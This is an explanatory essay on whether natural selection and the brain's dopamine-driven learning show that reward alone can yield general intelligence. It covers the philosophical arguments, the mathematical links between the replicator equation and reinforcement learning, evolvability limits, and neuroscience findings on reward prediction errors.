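# Do evolution and the brain show that reward-based learning can produce general intelligence, and how much computation did it take?

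## What is the argument from evolution, and what do its terms mean?

According to the argument from evolution, people can build machines with general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and perform well across most of the tasks humans can do, including new ones. In its simplest form, the argument is that natural selection made human minds without foresight, by keeping whatever reproduced best. Engineers can run a similar process on computers and can also plan ahead, so they should be able to make minds too.

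Some people conclude from this only that machine intelligence is possible. Others add that a learner needs only a score to improve against, since evolution seems to have had nothing else. Forecasters have also estimated how much computation evolution performed, as a guide to how much machines might need. The human brain is a second piece of evidence, because each person still has to learn a great deal after birth, and some of that learning is driven by rewards and punishments.

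### What natural selection needs

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. A population evolves by natural selection as long as its members differ from one another, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they reproduce. The fitness of an organism or a variant is the number of surviving offspring it is expected to have.

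These conditions leave out a lot. They don't mention genes, and they don't require a struggle over scarce resources: if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, its share of the population rises anyway. They don't even require organisms. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced new variants, and some of those copied faster than the original. One variant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present it doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. (An hour at those rates, if the raw materials lasted, would multiply the variant's numbers relative to the original about 40,000 times.)

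In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith takes a later version of Lewontin's conditions to mean that we should expect evolution wherever they hold. This is why they also apply to software. A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats. The big difference from nature is that a programmer chooses how the solutions are scored.

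### From Moravec to Chalmers

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), an essay mostly about computing power. He supported it with the fact that intelligence seems to have evolved more than once. Octopuses and humans share an ancestor that was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves, so octopuses evolved whatever intelligence they have separately. Moravec describes a filmed octopus faced with a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, retreats to its lair, returns to try again, and finally wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Crows and ravens are another case. Their last common ancestor with us lived some 300 million years ago, and birds use quite different brain regions for some of the learning that mammals do with the cortex.

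Moravec thought these examples "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same", and compared the situation with flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The rest of the case concerned computing power, which Moravec likened to engine power, because flight is very hard with a weak engine and easy with a strong one. Moravec estimated that the computers of 1976 fell short of an intelligent nervous system by a factor of about a million, and that electronics could close the gap in a decade. This part of the case doesn't draw on evolution, because it compares a computer with a finished brain and leaves out the computation it took to arrive at the brain's design.

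John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, read the essay that same month and doubted its conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would give human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. Both men therefore thought machine intelligence was possible, but they disagreed about what stood in the way. McCarthy also objected to taking nature's designs as a model, writing that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution".

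In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument in two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long. "Before long" here means within centuries, a much longer timescale than Moravec's decade. The conclusion makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build AI. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

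One objection to this argument is that evolution had outside help or needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so anyone who makes this objection has to deny the first premise instead of the second. This makes the argument clearer, but the first premise now needs more support. It is textbook biology that evolution produced human intelligence, but not that it did so without extraordinary luck, so the claim about luck has to be argued for.

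In a symposium on the paper, Arkady Plotnitsky worried that evolution's history was too complicated for anyone to reproduce. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that artificial evolution only has to produce an intelligent system, as natural evolution did, and may take a quite different route. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that this is feasible within centuries, and gives the evolutionary argument "a secondary role", behind the argument that we could simulate a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

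### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that the argument can mean two things, depending on whether engineers copy evolution's method or merely take encouragement from its success. Both versions start from the same pair of premises:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.

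"Non-hard" is a term of art. It describes a world in which workable designs for intelligence are plentiful, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with something as clever as a human. In the contrasting world, one living planet in 10^1000 gets that far. (Anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it happened, so our own existence can't by itself tell us which world we are in.)

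What Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from problem difficulty then goes on:

- If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, building its machine equivalent is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.
- So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces those steps with a claim about hardware:

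- Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat, in a time people can wait for, all the relevant searching that natural selection did among our ancestors.
- So, before long, running genetic algorithms will give us results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence among them.

The problem-difficulty version depends almost entirely on the step from evolution to engineers. Evolution had an enormous number of trials, so a problem that wasn't hard for evolution could still be too hard for us. Shulman and Bostrom note that the argument therefore needs optimism about researchers, which evolution's success can't justify. They add that enough optimism makes the argument pointless, because if engineers can solve problems far beyond the reach of blind search, it hardly matters what blind search achieved. This version is useful only to someone with moderate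 confidence in engineers, who trusts them to match evolution but not to succeed without its example.

The evolutionary-algorithms version depends on how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom judged that amount out of reach even after another century of Moore's law (the long-running trend of computers getting exponentially more powerful), unless better search methods save a huge amount of work. They therefore fall back on the problem-difficulty version. Both versions require the evolution of intelligence to have been non-hard. If it was hard, someone rerunning evolution might have to simulate vast numbers of planets to get one success.

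### Learning from reward

Neither version of the argument mentions reward. People introduce it when they describe natural selection as a kind of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, in which behaviour followed by higher reward becomes more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as sequential decision-making under uncertainty, in which a learner acts, something happens, and the learner adjusts.

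A simple example can introduce the terms. A robot mouse starts at the entrance of a small maze. If it turns left, it finds one crumb and the run ends. If it turns right, it finds nothing at first but enters a corridor, where a left turn leads to an empty dead end and a right turn leads to five crumbs.

The mouse's situation, entrance or corridor, is the *state*. A turn is an *action*. The number of crumbs the mouse finds after a turn is the *reward*, and the rule that sets the number of crumbs, one here and five there, is the *reward function*. The mouse's *policy* is its rule for choosing a turn in each state. The *return* is the total reward over the whole run.

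Suppose the mouse starts by turning at random. Half its runs bring one crumb, a quarter bring none and a quarter bring five, so its average return is 1.75. Now suppose it keeps a running average of the return that followed each turn, and increasingly favours the turns with the better averages. In the corridor, it soon comes to favour right, which brings five crumbs, over left, which brings none. At the entrance, a right turn brings no crumbs immediately, but runs that begin with a right turn average 2.5 crumbs at first, and that average rises towards five as the mouse gets better at the corridor. Runs that begin with a left turn always bring one. So the mouse learns to turn right twice without being told the route. It has to keep experimenting, though, because a mouse that finds the single crumb on its first run and turns left every time after that will never find the five.

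Researchers often count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, going right twice is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is still more than one crumb. With γ = 0.1, it is worth only 0.5, so the best policy changes to taking the single crumb, even though the maze and the crumbs are the same.

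In supervised learning, by contrast, a teacher provides the right answers, such as to turn right at the entrance and right again in the corridor. The learner has to match those answers and extend them to mazes it hasn't seen. With two possible turns, a disappointing reward is almost as informative as a correct answer, since a learner that finds one turn is bad can take the other. With a thousand possible actions, a correct answer is far more informative, because it identifies the action to take, while a disappointing reward only counts against the one action the learner tried.

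Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, is closer to learning from a teacher than to learning from rewards. The model learns to predict human-written text, and the text supplies the right answer at every step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, classifies this as self-supervised learning and treats reinforcement learning as the more complicated problem, because it leaves much more unspecified about the environment and the learner.

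### Counting computation

The claims about cost come in FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which for practical purposes means one addition or multiplication of the sort computers do on numbers with a fractional part. (There is even a legal definition. The EU's AI Act, in what appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers.)

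FLOP measures total computation, and FLOP/s measures its rate, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. The fastest supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom were writing, Japan's K computer, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the K computer could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A machine a tenth as fast would take ten years to reach the same total.

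Readers of this literature can easily confuse a total amount of computation with a rate. The figure forecasters usually give for evolution, about 10^41 FLOP, is the total for all the animal nervous systems that ever lived. Shulman and Bostrom use "FLOPS" to mean a rate, the speed a computer would need to run through all of evolution in one year. Comparing their numbers with a total requires multiplying them by the number of seconds in a year, which adds more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

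### Three claims that people run together

People use "evolution did it" to support three separate claims. The possibility claim is that a process like natural selection can produce general intelligence. The sufficiency claim is that reward alone can do this, without worked examples or human text to imitate. A strong form of this claim is called "reward is enough". The affordability claim is that engineers can pay for the computation.

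A person can consistently accept possibility while rejecting sufficiency and affordable cost. Consider a neuroscientist who accepts possibility because she is certain that natural selection built the human brain without miracles. She rejects sufficiency because she thinks children learn most of what they know by predicting what they will see next and by copying adults, so a machine that received only a reward number would never get as far as a child does. She also rejects affordable cost, because so many animals had to live and die during evolution that she thinks no computer could finish rerunning it. Pointing out again that evolution produced humans won't change her mind, because she already agrees.

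A defender of sufficiency can reply that if natural selection is itself a reward-based learner, with fitness as its reward, then reward has already been enough once, and the neuroscientist's point about children concerns only the last stage of the process. This reply works only if fitness is a reward in more than a loose sense. Even then, it establishes sufficiency only for a learner with as much computation as evolution used and a world as rich as our ancestors', so we still have to ask how much computation that was.

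## In what sense is evolution reinforcement learning?

Evolution can most naturally be read as reinforcement learning by treating each genome as a policy. A genome largely determines how an animal acts in the situations it meets, through the body and brain it builds. The animal's life is one run of the policy, called an episode, like one trip of the robot mouse through its maze. The return is the number of surviving offspring. Mutation supplies new policies, and the policies that lead to more surviving offspring become more common.

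The exact mathematical results use a different mapping, in which the whole population is the learner. Each genetic variant is an action, its share of the population is the probability of choosing that action, and fitness is the reward. There is only one state, so nothing corresponds to the maze's corridor. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a similar mapping, pairing population share with action probability and fitness with an action's expected payoff. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) depicts both processes as one feedback loop between agents and their environment. Selection changes how common each strategy is in a population, while reinforcement learning changes how likely an individual is to take each action.

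### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several variants that breed true. Variant *i* has $n_i$ members and grows at rate $f_i$, so $dn_i/dt = f_i n_i$. Write $p_i$ for its share of the population. The population as a whole grows at the average rate $\bar f = \sum_j p_j f_j$. A variant's share grows at the variant's own rate minus the population's rate, which gives

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

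This is the replicator equation. Variants that do better than average become more common, and variants that do worse become rarer. For populations with separate generations, *Making the most of potential* (Edhan, Hellman and Nehama, 2021) uses the version $p_i' = p_i w_i / \bar w$, where $w_i$ is the variant's fitness and $\bar w$ is the population's average fitness.

A variant with a 1% advantage that starts as 1% of the population reaches 99% after about 920 generations. Each generation multiplies the ratio of new type to old type by 1.01, and that ratio has to grow by a factor of 9,801, from 1:99 to 99:1. The variant's share is 7% after 200 generations, 35% after 400 and 80% after 600. Those 920 generations take 19 days for bacteria that divide every half hour and 23,000 years for people with 25-year generations.

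The mutation spreads slowly at the start and the end because the population then has little variation to select from. By Fisher's fundamental theorem, mean fitness rises in proportion to the variance of fitness in the population (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021, *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*). The calculation treats the population as infinite, so it leaves out luck. A real mutation starts as a single copy, and with a 1% advantage it has only about a 2% chance of escaping accidental early loss.

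### Getting the same equation from a reward learner

Now forget about biology and consider a program choosing among several actions. It keeps a score $\theta_i$ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

If action *i* brings reward $r_i$, the average reward is $\bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$. A policy-gradient method adjusts the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The slope of the average reward with respect to score *i* is $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, so a plain policy gradient changes each score in proportion to that slope.

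The *natural* policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move instead of how far the scores move. As *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows in a short remark, this correction cancels the factor $p_i$, and each score simply rises at the rate $r_i$. (Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so the average drops out.) A softmax probability changes at a rate equal to itself times the gap between its own score's rate of rise and the average rate. So

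$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

which is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness.

The match also holds for steps of ordinary size. According to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), a natural policy gradient step multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its expected return and then rescales. If the reward is the logarithm of fitness and the step size is one, the new probability is exactly $p_i w_i / \bar w$. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that an idealised update of PPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, takes the replicator form in continuous time.

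The plain policy gradient doesn't match selection. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) points out that its update contains an extra factor of the action's own probability, so a good action that has become rare recovers very slowly. In the example above, a plain policy gradient with the same step size would need about 10,800 updates to take the better option from 1% to 99%, while selection needs 920. Hennes and colleagues tested this with a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The plain learner had nearly abandoned tails when the opponent switched and was slow to return to it, while a learner that followed the replicator rule adapted quickly.

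These derivations all assume that the learner finds out the reward of every action at every step. A population roughly meets this assumption because all its variants are alive at once. An individual can try only one action at a time, but a simple rule called cross-learning still leads to the same equation. When the learner takes action *i* and receives a payoff *u* between 0 and 1, the rule raises the probability of *i* by $\alpha u(1 - p_i)$, where α is a small step size, and lowers the other probabilities so that the total stays 1. Averaged over the actions the learner might take, $p_i$ changes by $\alpha p_i(u_i - \bar u)$ per step. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* credits Börgers and Sarin (1997) with the proof that, as the steps get smaller, the learner's path approaches that of the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. This is the closest link between selection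 and learning by trial and error, because cross-learning uses only the reward for the action just taken.

### Genes as players

Sexual reproduction complicates the comparison with reinforcement learning because it breaks up successful combinations of genes. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) notes that without sex, selection is the same as the multiplicative weights algorithm with a single player. This algorithm chooses repeatedly among options. It keeps a weight for each option, multiplies the weight by a factor that grows with the option's latest payoff, and then rescales the weights.

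With sex, the players are the genes. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, proposed this picture, and the same four researchers published a fuller account in 2014. Each gene chooses among its alleles (the versions of that gene), the probability of a choice is the allele's frequency, and every gene receives the same payoff, namely the fitness of the organism they jointly build. If all fitness values lie between 1 − *s* and 1 + *s* for some small *s*, the frequency of an allele changes as

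$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{1 + s\,m_i}{1 + s\,\bar m},$$

where $m_i$ is the allele's average payoff over the partners it is likely to meet, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\bar m$ is the population average. This is multiplicative weights with step size *s*.

The robot mouse shows why the average over partners matters. In a population of mice with fixed habits, one gene might set the turn at the entrance and another the turn in the corridor. If each mouse has as many offspring as it finds crumbs, and all four alleles start at 50%, mice with the left-turning entrance allele have one offspring each. Mice with the right-turning allele have none or five, depending on the corridor gene, so they average 2.5. The population averages 1.75, so the right-turning entrance allele rises to 50% × 2.5/1.75, or 71%, in one generation. The learning mouse arrived at the same 2.5 by averaging its returns. Recombination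 thus lets selection credit one gene separately from the genes that accompany it.

Fitness in this example ranges from zero to five, which is far too wide for the 2012 theorem. Meir and Parkes removed that restriction. They also dropped the assumption that alleles of different genes occur independently, which they showed to be inconsistent with the population dynamics. Chastain and colleagues had interpreted their result as showing that sexual populations maximise a particular combination of fitness and diversity, but Meir and Parkes found that this property follows from convergence alone, whatever point the process converges to. *Game changing mutation* (Edhan and Hellman, 2025) adds that multiplicative weights exactly matches the replicator equation for separate generations when fitness itself is the multiplier, but doesn't approximate the continuous equation in the regime Chastain and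 colleagues studied.

### Why the match proves less than it seems to

Selection can be mapped exactly onto reinforcement learning in several ways, but it can be mapped onto other processes in similar ways, which weakens any argument that relies on these mappings. Bayes' rule, for example, updates the probability of each hypothesis by multiplying it by how well the hypothesis predicted the data, then dividing by the average predictive success. This is the same formula, $p_i w_i / \bar w$, with predictive success as fitness. By this standard, a population performs Bayesian inference as much as it learns from reward.

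Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives natural selection, Bayesian updating, Newton's method and gradient descent (the standard way of training neural networks) from one formula. The formula comes from the Price equation, which assumes nothing about biology and only splits a change in an average into parts. Frank describes the formula as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Since it also covers supervised learning, its fit to evolution can't show that reward was responsible for what evolution produced.

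The replicator equation also leaves out the hardest part of evolution, which is finding good genomes. A variant with a share of zero stays at zero, so the equation describes only competition among variants that already exist. The human genome has about three billion letters with four possibilities each, so any population can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes.

### Searching with mutations

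Evolution strategies are a family of algorithms that search by mutating one current design. The design is a list of *d* numbers, θ, such as the connection strengths in a neural network. The program makes *n* copies, adds random noise to each, scores them, and estimates which way to move:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{n} F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_k)\,\varepsilon_k.$$

Here *F* is the score, σ is the size of the mutations, and each $\varepsilon_k$ is a list of *d* independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The program adds a small multiple of $\hat g$ to θ and repeats the process.

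The estimator measures the slope of the average score over mutants scattered around θ, which can differ from the slope at θ. This makes it useful when the score has jumps or no known formula. To see why it works, suppose the score changes linearly near θ, with slope *g*. A mutant's score then differs from the original's by $\sigma\,\varepsilon\cdot g$. Multiplying that difference by ε/σ and averaging over many mutants leaves *g*, because the random numbers in ε are unrelated to one another and so the other terms average to zero.

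Selection changes a population in much the same way. According to one part of Frank's formula, selection changes the average value of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. If the traits in a population vary around their average the way the program's mutants vary around θ, this covariance is σ² times $\hat g$, so the average moves toward higher fitness without anyone calculating a slope.

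The trouble is that each mutant returns a single score, which has to serve for all *d* numbers. A mutant with one helpful change also has random changes everywhere else, and the estimator gives them all credit. On a straight slope, even after subtracting the score of the unmutated design, the average squared error of the estimate is (*d* + 1)/*n* times the squared length of the true slope. For a design with ten numbers, eleven mutants bring the error down to the size of the signal. For a design with a million numbers it takes about a million mutants. (Numbers that barely affect the score add harmless noise, so the effective *d* can be much smaller, which may help to explain why evolution strategies can work on language models with billions of parameters.)

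By comparison, backpropagation, the usual method for neural networks, calculates all *d* slopes with roughly as much computation as a few evaluations of the network. It requires information about how the network's output depends on each number, and natural selection has nothing like that. Nakashima and Kobayashi therefore call random mutation "zero-th order" search. They simulated organisms that also inherit a record of their ancestors' types and shift their own behaviour towards it. Lineages with worse strategies tend to die out, so the survivors' records indicate which changes increase fitness. The simulated populations found the best strategy faster this way than with random mutation alone.

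### What can selection learn efficiently?

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant models evolution as a form of learning from examples, to study which mechanisms could evolve in realistic populations and times. An organism meets various conditions and either responds or doesn't respond to each. An ideal function gives the best response in every condition, and the organism's performance is the correlation between its responses and the ideal ones across the conditions it meets. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, and selection favours those that perform measurably better, or keeps neutral ones if none do. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class without the number of mutants, trials or generations growing exponentially with the size of the problem.

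Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a certain restricted learner can learn, as the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes. This learner never sees an individual example. It can only query how well a proposed rule correlates with the right answers over all examples, and the reply is accurate only to within some margin of error. It is easy to prove that this learner can learn any evolvable class, because a mutant's performance is just such a correlation. To prove the converse, Feldman constructed mutations that simulate the learner's queries. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) describes one step, which replaces each query with a modest number of yes-or-no queries about whether a correlation exceeds some threshold. Selection can settle these because whether a mutant spreads depends on whether its performance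 is high enough.

Selection can therefore learn efficiently only where partly correct behavior is rewarded more than wrong behavior. Suppose an animal gets many signals, each independently present half the time, and should respond only when signals 1 and 3 are both present. A mutant that responds to two wrong signals instead makes the right choice 62.5% of the time. A mutant with one correct signal is right 75% of the time, and one with both is right 100% of the time, so selection can favor each improvement.

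Now suppose the animal should respond when exactly one of signals 1 and 3 is present. A mutant that compares signals 1 and 2 is right 50% of the time, the same as one that compares two irrelevant signals or never responds. More generally, the ideal response might be a parity, which means it depends on whether an odd number of the signals in some unknown set are present. A mutant that uses any wrong set is right exactly 50% of the time. With 20 signals there are about a million possible sets, and with 100 about 10^30. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) recounts Valiant's observation that parities aren't evolvable even when all combinations of signals are equally common. Feldman later showed that some much simpler rules, such as comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, can't evolve either if the process has to work for every possible distribution of conditions.

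A learner that sees individual examples can solve the parity problem easily. Each example gives one equation about which signals matter, and a few more than 20 random examples are usually enough to solve for 20 signals. If there are only two possible responses, a reward learner that remembers each situation and its reward could do this too. Selection can't do this, because an animal's number of offspring reflects only the combined results of all its responses.

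These limits depend on the details of the model. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) reports that with other ways of measuring performance, selection matches a learner that can query a wider range of averages, though that learner cannot learn parities either. The limits also apply only to a single stretch of evolution towards one ideal function. Valiant suggests that complex organisms came from a series of evolvable targets, each made reachable by the environment and by what had already evolved. So the theory does not rule out the evolution of brains. But it means that the order in which organisms faced problems may have been as important as selection itself, and a programmer who copied only selection would leave out that order.

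### Where the mapping breaks down

In the maze, a fixed rule determines the number of crumbs, but no such rule determines fitness. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) points out that the fitness function is not defined anywhere in nature. It emerges as organisms survive and reproduce, and it changes as their rivals evolve.

When an animal's reward depends on how others behave, selection can lower the average reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives the example of animals contesting a resource worth 2. Two peaceful "doves" share it and get 1 each. An aggressive "hawk" takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight and, after counting injuries, average −1 each. In a population of doves, a hawk does twice as well as its neighbours, so hawks spread until they make up half the population. Both types then average 0.5, half of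 what everyone got when there were only doves. Edhan and Hellman restate an older theorem that, given a suitable measure of distance, selection raises mean fitness as steeply as possible, but the theorem applies when each genotype's fitness is fixed.

Changing rewards don't disqualify evolution as reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning programs that train against one another face them too. Two programs that learn rock-paper-scissors by playing each other can keep changing strategies in response to each other indefinitely. Selection can also cope with changing rewards. Edhan and colleagues show that however much the environment varies, a population's long-run growth rate matches that of whichever genotype does best in hindsight. In asexual populations, this is because the population includes that genotype's descendants, so it can't be smaller than they are. If the genotype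 started as 1% of the population, the population will always be at least a hundredth of the size it would have been if every member had started with that genotype. But the guarantee covers only genotypes that were present at the start.

A more serious difference is that evolution gets very little feedback. An animal that makes one decision a minute, twelve hours a day for ten years, makes about 2.6 million decisions, and selection responds only to how many offspring it leaves. In the mouse example, selection credited each gene separately, but each gene controlled exactly one turn. Real genes influence many decisions, and the number of offspring doesn't show which of them helped. Abrantes and colleagues make the same criticism of evolutionary algorithms, which discard the sequence of situations and actions in each simulated life. They built a reward function that tracks how well an agent's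 genes survive and spread, and used it to train agents with reinforcement learning. In two simple simulated worlds, these agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. This reward is possible only in a simulation, because someone outside the world has to count the genes.

Selection also has no goal. An engineer can say that a program's reward function was wrong if the program learned to collect crumbs when it was supposed to find the exit. Fitness can't be wrong in this way, because nobody chose it. But this difference is about where the reward came from. The update rule in a reinforcement learning program has no goal either, and it would run the same way if the rewards had come about by accident.

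Evolution can be called reinforcement learning under a broad definition. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the task of reinforcement learning as using observed rewards to learn an optimal or nearly optimal policy. Evolution fits this description if the genome is the policy and the number of offspring is the reward, at least while the environment is steady enough for "optimal" to mean something. Mutation serves as exploration because it introduces a change in a few individuals before selection spreads it to the rest. The definition sets no requirement for how often rewards arrive or how a learner uses them, so sparse feedback doesn't disqualify evolution. But the definition is so broad that almost any search guided by a score would also qualify.

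On this definition, evolution is reinforcement learning, but very little follows from calling it that. The possibility claim doesn't depend on the label. People who argue that reward is sufficient for general intelligence can use it, but evolution's reward was a score for a whole life, so the label can't show that step-by-step rewards would be enough for a program. It also can't show that the computation is feasible, because two methods can have the same objective and need very different amounts of computation to reach it. Evolution also produced brains, which get feedback within seconds and can learn from individual events, so part of what looks like the achievement of selection may be due to a different kind of learning.

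## How far does the brain learn from reward?

The brain is a better candidate than evolution for reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense, because it gets feedback within seconds. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have also had a specific theory of how the brain learns from reward, in which certain cells release dopamine according to how much better things turn out than expected.

### Temporal-difference learning

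The robot mouse in the maze had to finish a run before it could update its averages. A learner can do better by updating along the way, just as someone waiting for a bus knows that things have improved when the bus turns the corner, before it stops.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this idea into an algorithm in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn to predict. The learner keeps a value *V* for each situation, which estimates the total discounted reward still to come. After each step it calculates

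$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}),$$

where *r* is the reward on that step and γ is the discount factor. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error. It compares what the learner has just received and can now expect with what it expected a moment ago. The learner then adds αδ to *V*(now), where α is the learning rate.

Suppose an animal hears a tone, then sees a light, then hears a click, and then gets juice worth 1. All values start at zero, α is 0.5, and γ is 1 to keep the numbers simple.

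| Trial | Error for the tone | Error for the light | Error for the click | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 |

On the first trial, only the click gains value, because juice follows it directly. On the second, the click is already worth 0.5, so the light before it gains value too. The tone gains value on the third. With more trials, all three values approach 1 and these errors disappear.

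The animal can still be surprised in two ways. If it can't tell when the next tone will come, the tone raises its expectation of juice and produces an error of about +1. If the juice fails to arrive after the click, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

The formula also explains blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a sound that is then played with the light before the same food. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

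### What dopamine neurons do

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this algorithm with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.

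When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired well below their resting rate at the moment the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time, so the monkey's brain must have been keeping track of when to expect the juice.

These are the errors in the worked example: a burst for unexpected juice, a burst for the earliest sign of juice, and a dip when expected juice doesn't come. But only 55 to 80% of the neurons showed these responses. Most also fired for new and attention-grabbing stimuli, usually for just a few presentations, whether or not a reward followed.

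Recordings also can't show that the bursts cause learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the experiment that did most to settle this, by Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues in 2013. They used blocking, in which an extra cue is added to one that already predicts the reward. The reward is expected, so there should be no error and the rats should learn nothing about the extra cue. When the researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons to create an artificial burst, the rats did learn about it. Other researchers silenced the neurons and got the effects of a negative error.

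### Many predictions at once

In the formula, *V* is a single number, an average. AI researchers had found that programs often do much better if they learn the whole range of possible rewards. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for this kind of learning in mice in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020).

Learning the spread of rewards takes only a small change to the algorithm. Suppose a cue leads to one drop of juice half the time and to nothing otherwise. A learner that adjusts equally to good and bad surprises settles on a prediction of 0.5. If it adjusts three times as strongly to good surprises, its prediction *V* settles where 3(1 − *V*) = *V*, which gives 0.75. With the opposite bias it settles on 0.25. A set of neurons with different biases therefore records the spread as well as the average.

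In the first experiment, each reward was one of seven volumes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. A 5-microlitre reward made 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fire above their resting rate and 10 fire below it. If all the neurons shared one prediction, they should have switched from below to above at the same volume. The same split appeared within a single mouse, so it didn't come from differences between animals. Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises also needed larger rewards before they switched, as the theory predicts.

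In the second experiment, mice were given smells that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Ten of 31 dopamine neurons were significantly optimistic, responding to the 50% smell more as they did to the 90% smell than to the 10% one, and nine were significantly pessimistic. Chance would have produced about three such neurons in total. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found a similar pattern in the frontal cortex of monkeys, so it isn't confined to dopamine neurons. These differences between neurons make the brain's predictions richer, but the predictions are still about reward.

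### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that dopamine helps an animal learn how often a tone came before juice. In temporal-difference learning, the animal instead learns how often juice follows a tone. These frequencies can be very different. If a tone sounds 100 times and juice arrives ten times, always just after a tone, then juice follows only 10% of tones, but a tone precedes 100% of juice deliveries.

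Looking back has an advantage. An animal meets countless sights and sounds that might predict something, but rewards are rare, so it is easier to wait for a reward and then search memory for what came before. Bayes' rule turns the result into a prediction:

$$P(\text{juice after tone}) = P(\text{tone before juice}) \times \frac{P(\text{juice})}{P(\text{tone})}.$$

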